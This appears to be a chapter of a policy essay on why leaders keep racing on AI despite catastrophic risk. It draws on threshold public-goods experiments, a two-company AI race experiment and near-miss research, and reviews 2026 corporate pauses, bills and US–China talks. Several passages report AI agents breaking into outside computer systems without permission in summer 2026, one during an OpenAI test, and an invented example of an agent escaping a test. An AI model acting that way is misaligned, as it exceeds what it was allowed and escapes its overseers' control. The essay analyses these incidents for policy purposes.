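The players in that game knew how much they had to pay to avoid the loss. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) examined what happens when players don't know. It divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten and gave each student 20 poker chips to keep or contribute. Ten chips cost €0.10 each to contribute and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each player in the group €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, every player lost about €15.

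Students first proposed a nonbinding target for the group and made a nonbinding pledge. They then made their real contributions in a single round. In some versions, after everyone had contributed, a spinning wheel on the screen determined the size of the loss, the number of chips needed to avert it, or both.

| What players knew | Average target proposed | Average contributed by the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
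|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of €15, threshold of 150 chips | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss between €10 and €20, threshold of 150 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss of €15, threshold between 100 and 200 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Loss between €10 and €20, threshold between 100 and 200 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not visibly make groups worse at averting it. When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed higher targets than when it was known, but contributed about half as much. Sixteen of the 20 groups facing an uncertain threshold gave so little that they were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of suffering it.

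The students also broke their pledges more often when the threshold was unknown. At least three quarters gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged when the threshold was known. Each of the two failures with a known threshold happened because one person broke a pledge.

### Why a known threshold helps

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players contribute 15 each. If the tenth player also contributes 15, the group is safe. If she holds back her five expensive chips, she saves €5 but loses €15. Her contribution is pivotal (it determines whether the group succeeds), so she has no reason to free-ride as long as she trusts the others to contribute.

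If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group does best by contributing all 200 chips. Each player would then finish with €10, whereas each would lose €4 if nobody contributed. But if the other nine contribute everything, the tenth player can save €10 by holding back her ten expensive chips. The resulting 10% chance of disaster costs her only €1.50 on average, and she loses another €0.50 of the payment for chips, so she is €8 better off on average. The risk she creates costs the group €15 on average, but the other nine bear most of that. They have the same incentive, and if every player holds back the expensive chips, disaster is almost certain.

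In the benchmark's terms, a player's Δp is large when everyone knows the threshold and the others do their share, but when nobody knows the threshold, each chip removes only a little risk. If scientists could prove that any AI above a certain size would escape control, a laboratory whose rivals stayed below that size would know that exceeding it meant disaster. When no such size is known, each new model brings a definite gain and adds a little to the risk.

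### How much uncertainty is too much

The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to the player who contributes it, so she should contribute it if

€15 / R > €0.95

This is true when R is less than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with 500 students.

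| Possible thresholds | What one more €1 chip saves its contributor on average | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15, if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed where the formula predicts, between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20. The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version also had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. The results in the top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they may come from the same groups. If so, this is more an extension of the earlier experiment than an independent repeat.

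Narrowing the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 20 led players to contribute more, but no group averted the loss. Better science about when AI becomes dangerous might therefore do little to slow a race until the estimates are quite precise. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings of a climate threshold may come too late or turn out to be false alarms.

The formula also predicts that if the loss were €150 and nothing else changed, players could tolerate a range of about 158 chips, so cooperation would make sense in every version of the experiment. If the cost and payment for each chip also grew tenfold, the limit would return to 15.8 chips. A worse AI catastrophe could thus make cooperation easier, but not if the gains from racing grew just as fast.

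According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when damage only builds up gradually. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties where the fear of disaster isn't enough to make groups cooperate. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that stay out of it. An AI treaty could similarly deny advanced chips to countries that refused to join.

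### Other tests of the same idea

A separate experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, also found that uncertainty about the threshold reduces cooperation. Every group succeeded when players knew the threshold. Groups did worst when players knew neither the threshold nor the odds of each possible threshold, which is closer to the position of leaders deciding about AI. However, *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that other researchers found no significant difference between known and unknown odds.

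Communication seems to help groups avert a shared loss. In the first of these two studies, groups did better when players signalled early that they would contribute and shared the burden fairly. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that players did better when they could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. Messages did not change the behaviour of committed free riders, but they helped the other players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind. Communication might likewise help an AI agreement survive one reluctant company, but not if that company could cause a catastrophe alone.

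Manfred Milinski and Stefania Innocenti used a ten-round climate game to test whether people cooperate once they have suffered some of the damage. Even repeated damage did not reliably lead groups to do more, according to the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection*.

### When the benefit comes later

Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, varied the date of the reward instead of the threshold. Six players again had €40 each and had to raise €120 together. If they succeeded, each earned another €45, which some groups would get the next day and others seven weeks later. In a third version, the researchers would instead spend this money on planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit people several decades later.

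In *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013), 70% of groups reached the target when the reward was money paid the next day. Delaying payment by seven weeks reduced cooperation, but less than offering trees as the reward did. None of the 11 groups playing for trees reached the target, although one came close, raising €116.

The third version, with the trees, changed who benefited as well as when. A player who paid her €20 share could get €45 back in the first two versions but nothing in the third, so someone who cared only about her own money would have paid nothing in the third, however quickly the trees grew. The seven-week version is the better test of impatience, and the effect there was smaller.

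A leader who expects an AI catastrophe in 30 years is more like the players with the trees, because others would get most of the benefit of her restraint. If she expects it during her own term, she is more like the players waiting for cash. But all the players knew when the benefit would come, so the experiment doesn't show how groups behave when the date is uncertain.

Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, repeated two of the versions in Western Australia and found a similar pattern, with groups cooperating well for cash the next day and poorly for trees. Cooperation recovered in a third set of groups, who also played for trees but read three short passages during the game. One passage was about death and the mark people leave behind, one about the helplessness of future generations, and one about the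 sacrifices of those who fought in the Second World War.

Many leaders already care about their legacy, so appealing to it might work on them too. It could also backfire, since a president might want to be remembered for winning the AI race.

### A race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) added a feature these games lack, a rival who gets ahead by refusing to cooperate. Players recruited online competed in pairs as companies seeking "technological supremacy". In each round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or the two companies split the points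 if they were level.

Unsafe development could also lose the winner all its earnings from the race. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, if the winner had chosen unsafe development in every round, and half that if it had done so in half the rounds.

Even at the highest risk, a company could raise its expected score by playing unsafe once. If both companies play safe throughout a nine-round race, each gets 59 points. If one plays unsafe in a single round, it wins by half a step with a 10% risk of ruin, and its expected score is about 99 points. If both play unsafe in every round, each has an expected score of only about 7.

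Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. This drop is uncertain because the researchers added the 10% version later and far more of its players came from South Africa. Once they adjusted for players' backgrounds and the pairing, the difference could have been due to chance.

A player's most recent experience of the rival predicted their choices better than their willingness to gamble in a separate task, which made no clear difference. In one analysis, the odds of choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned the analyses of rivals and race position in advance, and they caution that these associations may not be causal.

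They conclude that competition can make people take risks even when they don't underestimate them. But their results don't rule out misjudgement. In their model, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% should make it best to start safely and then copy the rival, yet real players were no more careful at 90%. Perhaps the players watched their rival so closely that they neglected the risk.

In this game, only a winner who had cut corners could be ruined. A disaster that hit both companies would give a player less reason to play safe, because she could suffer it even if she did. In the extreme case that Tan models, the shared danger has no effect on her decision.

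*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with AI language models in the same race and in a version with more than two companies. The models followed more extreme strategies than people did, so a government that used them to rehearse an AI race could misjudge how its human rivals would behave.

### Misjudgement or incentive

The unknown-threshold experiments are the clearest evidence that groups can fail to avert a disaster even when they judge it accurately. The students had played five practice rounds, and in a questionnaire afterwards their average estimates of the threshold and the loss were close to the true averages. Risk-averse students contributed no more than the others. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that misperception of risk had not caused the collapse. These students would have learned nothing new from a warning about the danger, but a known threshold or a penalty for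 free-riding could have changed what they did.

The students gave more than self-interest alone would explain. With the threshold between 100 and 200, a purely selfish group would have contributed nothing, but these groups contributed about 77 chips. Many students gave exactly their ten cheap chips, which cost them €1 in total. People may be willing to make small sacrifices for safety, such as publishing a test report, even when they won't make the large ones needed to avert the danger.

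These results do not rule out misjudgement by leaders, because the experimenters removed most opportunities for it. Students knew the possible losses and the odds, and losing €15 is easy to imagine. A president has to estimate for herself a disaster that nobody has seen. She could both underweight it and have an incentive to race, and the experiments can't measure how much each contributes to her decision.

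The students' situation also differs greatly from a government's. A free rider in Magdeburg could save at most €11 and gained no power over the others, so the temptation to free-ride in an AI race could be far greater. But governments can negotiate for months, punish cheating and make side payments, none of which the students could do.

The students also had an advantage over governments in that nobody could lie about having paid. The computer recorded every contribution and showed it to the whole group at the end. A country that agreed to pause AI development might keep training a model in secret. A rival that expected this could refuse to pause, even if both countries knew exactly where the danger began.

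## Whether visible AI incidents change the weight leaders give to catastrophe

The students in Magdeburg found out where the threshold was only after they had contributed. Leaders may get an earlier warning, because AI systems can fail in small ways before they fail in large ones. Some people therefore expect the imbalance in how leaders weigh race gains and catastrophe to correct itself. They think leaders neglect the danger while they only read about it, but would slow down once a few frightening accidents made it as real to them as a rival's new model. Weber expected concern about climate change to grow in much the same way as the damage mounted.

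### How bad a catastrophe has to look

Roussel and colleagues express this expectation mathematically in their May 2026 model of two states. A moratorium on superintelligence (a halt to its development) becomes the best choice for each state once a catastrophe looks bad enough compared with the value of winning. The table, calculated from the model's formulas, shows how bad it has to look, with the harm given as a multiple of the value of winning. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier example from this model: a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, and the state that loses the race gets nothing.

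| Stronger state's chance of winning if both choose the same policy | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Harm below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: both pause or both race, depending on trust | Harm above 8.9 |
| 73% | Harm below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3: both pause or both race, depending on trust | Harm above 4.3 |
| 88% | Harm below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races | Harm above 3.6 |

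In the earlier worked example, a catastrophe was ten times as bad as winning was good, enough for both states to pause in every row. But behaviour need not change gradually as leaders become more afraid. If two evenly matched states used to think a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, and now think it would be 1.5 times as bad, they will race exactly as before. A few accidents could therefore make leaders more afraid of catastrophe without changing their behaviour.

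Leaders act on the harm they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived harm has been rising. As evidence, they cite the 30,000 people who signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and the American executive order on AI safety that followed in October. A month later, 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic risks at Bletchley Park in England, and several governments then set up institutes to test AI models. These events followed warnings from scientists, without any serious accident. They are weak evidence that governments were approaching a threshold, because declarations and institutes don't slow a country down in the race. Trump also revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

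An accident is also more likely to change how probable leaders think human extinction is than how bad they think it would be, since most already know it would be terrible. If two evenly matched states come to believe that racing carries a 30% chance of losing control instead of 15%, and that it gives them no more speed than before, the thresholds in the top row fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.3 and 3.1. Better evidence about the probability can thus make a pause possible even if nobody's view of the harm changes.

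An accident can also make winning the race look more valuable. An AI system that breaks into well-defended computers against its makers' wishes would be very useful to a government that could direct it. If an accident raises the perceived harm and the perceived value of winning by the same proportion, the states' choices stay the same. An accident may also convince leaders that someone can build superintelligence. In the model, doubt about this favours a pause. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to win lowers the thresholds for evenly matched states to 0.8 and 2.2. Leaders who lost that doubt would need to fear catastrophe much more before they paused.

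To stop the race, an incident also has to frighten both leaders. Suppose two states are evenly matched, but one thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, while the other thinks the two are equal in size. The first will pause and the second will race, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states see catastrophe as equally bad, and leave differing beliefs to later research.

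### Disasters that changed policy

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and officials to a problem at the same time. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares how American politicians responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* spill is a clear example of a focusing event that led to a change in policy. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Seventeen months later, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required new tankers to have double hulls.

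Birkland found that attention to a disaster was often not enough to change policy. Engineers and scientists used each earthquake to press for better preparation, but hurricanes had few such advocates, and Congress mostly responded to them with relief money. AI has plenty of advocates with proposals ready. But people could more easily dispute the significance of an AI accident that does little visible damage than that of an oil spill, which has an obvious cause and leaves dead birds on a beach.

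The Cuban missile crisis is a closer parallel, because it frightened two rivals at once and ended without catastrophe. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Messages between the two governments took hours to arrive, and at the height of the crisis the leaders resorted to broadcasting some of them. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

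The hotline required almost no sacrifice and gave neither side an advantage. The test ban required a real but limited sacrifice. Both countries went on testing underground, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the 1980s. They left underground tests out of the treaty partly because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Each could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, so neither had to trust the other, but secret AI training runs are still harder to detect than those tests were.

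The treaty also had other causes. The two sides had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and parents were worried about radioactive fallout in milk well before the missiles reached Cuba. Kennedy and Khrushchev had also spent thirteen days fearing for their own countries, which is a stronger lesson than reading a report about a failed AI test. The precedent suggests that a severe enough scare can lead rivals to accept modest limits they can verify, but not that it will end a race.

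### When a near miss reassures people

People can also take comfort from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including NASA staff, to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned spacecraft who had skipped an investigation into a possible design flaw because of time pressure. One group read that the mission went smoothly. A second read that the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because the Sun happened to be in a helpful position. A third read that the Sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, but participants rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and lower after the loss.

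Near misses also affected what people chose to do. In another of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, participants ran an imaginary Mars rover and decided whether to drive through a dust storm or wait for it to pass. Those who learned that earlier rovers had come through such storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses make the same odds feel less dangerous.

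An example with invented numbers shows how much reading a near miss this way can mislead a leader. Suppose she thinks her company's safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak. An AI agent has a 2% chance of escaping from a test in a given year if the safeguards are strong, and a 20% chance if they are weak. Half of all escapes do serious harm, and the other half do none. This year an agent escapes and does no harm. If she takes the escape into account, she should now be 91% sure that the safeguards are weak. If she only notes that the year passed without harm, her estimate of the chance that they are weak falls from 50% to 48%.

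How people interpret a near miss seems to determine whether it makes them more or less cautious. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, ran experiments about hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened.

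*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found a similar split among US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after accidents, including their competitors', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger. Airlines also had thorough records and a regulator that read them, so AI companies may learn less from their own failures when the danger isn't obvious.

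Whether AI accidents make leaders more careful may therefore depend on who explains them first. Leaders may be more likely to see an accident as a near-disaster if an outside investigator finds that only luck limited the damage than if the company announces that it caught and fixed the problem.

### What the companies gave up

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from several leading companies got into outside computer systems without permission. What followed is a rough test of these ideas, but only restraint that gives up part of the race gain reveals much about how a leader weighs that gain against catastrophe. An emergency phone line, for example, takes nothing away from the race gain. If it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, that reduction is worth 10 in the earlier worked example, so even a leader who gives catastrophe a tenth of its proper weight would install it.

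OpenAI had already paused one large training run when Amodei called for a joint slowdown on 12 September. Altman said he agreed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Their endorsements didn't commit anyone to slowing down. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It says this came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in making that claim, but customers and rivals did not wait for it to finish the work.

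On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. In the earlier example of a company whose lead was worth 30 a year, a six-week delay would cost about 3.5 if the company lost its lead for that time. This is a real sacrifice, but small compared with the company's total revenue of 100.

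Part of the delay also helps Anthropic compete. Amodei said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and to improve the model's alignment. Better protection makes the model harder for a rival to steal, which Anthropic would want even if AI posed no danger. Amodei also described the delay as a precaution, not a response to any particular security incident. If so, the summer's events were at most one influence on it.

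Anthropic's CEO wants the law to require more than his company does voluntarily. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he proposes making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful models to develop their successors, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own waiting period. He would also require independent safety tests and let the government block models that fail them. He still rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

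Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. As Common Dreams reports, he said the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophe. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objected that even Amodei's plan would let AI progress speed up dramatically. Lobbying records are better evidence of what a company will accept than essays are, although a company may back a weak bill because it thinks a strong one can't pass.

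OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up, and for the first step they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI suggested setting the steps partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and said it would publish its own perplexity figures despite their commercial value.

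An agreed limit of this kind might turn an unknown threshold into a known one, which greatly helped the groups in Magdeburg. However, the students there knew the actual threshold for disaster. Laboratories that agreed on a perplexity score would know when a competitor had passed it, but not whether disaster lay just before or just after that point. OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Published scores would help with that if the rivals reported theirs honestly.

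### What governments agreed to

Two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its agents in July, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in committee on 26 November. The bill excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The July break-in began during a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

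Other bills did no better in the autumn. In mid-September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The same day, Roll Call reported that there was no consensus in Congress and that Trump still opposed regulation (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to suspend advanced AI development until safety rules were in place. Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar (*Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*).

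The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a safety committee on each board. The Associated Press described it in a headline as an accord to "self-police". Because the accord is voluntary, it would not oblige a company to stop if an audit revealed a danger.

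Trump also discussed AI with Xi Jinping, China's leader, in Washington on 24 September. The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026) reports that he wrote that day that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. But Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not say which incidents would count or what each side would have to share. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence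 dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

By November the dialogue had become slightly more ambitious. Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could matter if neither leader will pause until both are frightened, because shared tests would show them the same dangers. As of 19 November, however, officials had not settled the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

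Trump and Xi met again that day in Shenzhen, China. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese government's news agency gave a more general account, saying Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement included the agreement on military decisions. The idea also predated the summer's accidents. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

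Neither country gave up any part of the race in Shenzhen. Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead", and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep advancing. Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", but also that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump was open to reasonable rules, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Trump put the cost of regulation in dollars but was vague about the harm a catastrophe would do, although a leader who weighed the danger carefully might make the same objection to bad rules.

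Washington did take costly action that autumn, but against China. After allegations that restricted chips had reached China through a company in Singapore, the Commerce Department closed a loophole on 16 November that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department blacklisted the company a week later. Commerce agents had already spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. The blacklisting came less than a month after The New York Times reported that American officials suspected one of the company's former executives of working for Chinese intelligence. Publicity may have prompted the department to act on a suspicion it already had, and according to the self-correcting view, visible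 AI accidents would have the same effect.

The next chance for a larger agreement is the summit of the G20, a group of major economies, on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). Trump and Xi may meet there for the fourth time this year. The summit itself has modest prospects because the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. The accidents probably don't explain the thin agenda, since Patrick (2026) reported on 1 July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that Washington had already cut it back.

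### Public opinion before and after

Many Americans were worried about AI long before the summer of 2026. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity, and a YouGov poll from the same year in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned that it might cause human extinction. About 60% supported a six-month pause. In 2025, 64% told the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, that nobody should develop it until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

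After the accidents, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll at the midterm elections on 3 November said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because this question differs from the earlier ones, the polls can't show whether the accidents made people more afraid. The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, which voters may oppose because of electricity bills or noise. And a person can worry about AI for years without voting on it, so the issue may have become more important to voters without anyone changing their mind about the danger.

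How important voters consider the issue may matter more to a politician. The Canadian local politicians described earlier were less likely to plan for the long term if they thought voters were short-sighted. An exit poll gives politicians direct evidence that voters care about AI. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress, have since promised investigations of AI companies, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. Lau and colleagues caution that it is unclear what Congress will do.

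### How the predictions fared

If people feel the risk of rare disasters too weakly, the accidents should have most affected those who saw them up close. Consistent with this, company leaders, who could read the records of what their agents had done, gave up more than heads of government, who heard about it in briefings. But the pauses also protected the companies from lawsuits and embarrassment, so they would make sense even for leaders who weren't worried about human extinction.

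Commercial motives also make the calls for regulation harder to interpret. Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public in November, and a reputation for care could reassure investors as well as legislators. In June, before the break-ins became public, Amodei had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were far too slow for AI. He was also calling for binding rules and for the government to block models that failed safety tests, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. By November he had gone further, asking for a slowdown and delaying his own company's work, but more capable models could explain those steps just as well as the accidents could.

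If leaders see the danger but are still rewarded for racing, they should call for common rules, sign agreements that commit them to little, and rarely hold back alone. Governments behaved almost exactly this way. The American government is known to have held back its own companies' models only once in 2026, when it briefly banned two of Anthropic's in June, before the summer's break-ins. OpenAI's September pause fits less well, because the company stopped work while its competitors continued. In Tan's model, one player's restraint removes none of the shared danger, so a company has no reason to pause alone. The pause is easier to explain if a company can be blamed for its own accidents.

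Leaders who thought the danger was overstated, or who feared losing the race more, would probably treat the accidents as ordinary faults and carry on. Trump mostly did. In September he called fears about AI a hoax, and in November he called the technology "almost completely good". But he also said in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it", and that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. His party had just lost control of Congress. He may have been responding to the accidents, the voters or Xi, but his remarks don't show which.

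The strongest version of the self-correcting view, that a few visible accidents are enough to stop a race, failed its first test. Five months after the July break-in, neither the United States nor China had paused, and both still wanted to win. A weaker version could still be right, because Roussel and colleagues' model allows leaders to become more worried for some time before they change course. The law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill took more than three times as long to pass. Allowing for this delay also makes the model hard to test, because a government that never pauses may not have reached its threshold.

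Dillon and Tinsley's work suggests another possibility, that leaders will relax as months pass without a worse accident. The companies showed no public sign of this by early December, but their investigations were recent and the break-ins had been embarrassing. The summer's damage was also tiny compared with a catastrophe, so leaders who gave great weight to human extinction and leaders who gave it none could both have decided that they needed better computer security.
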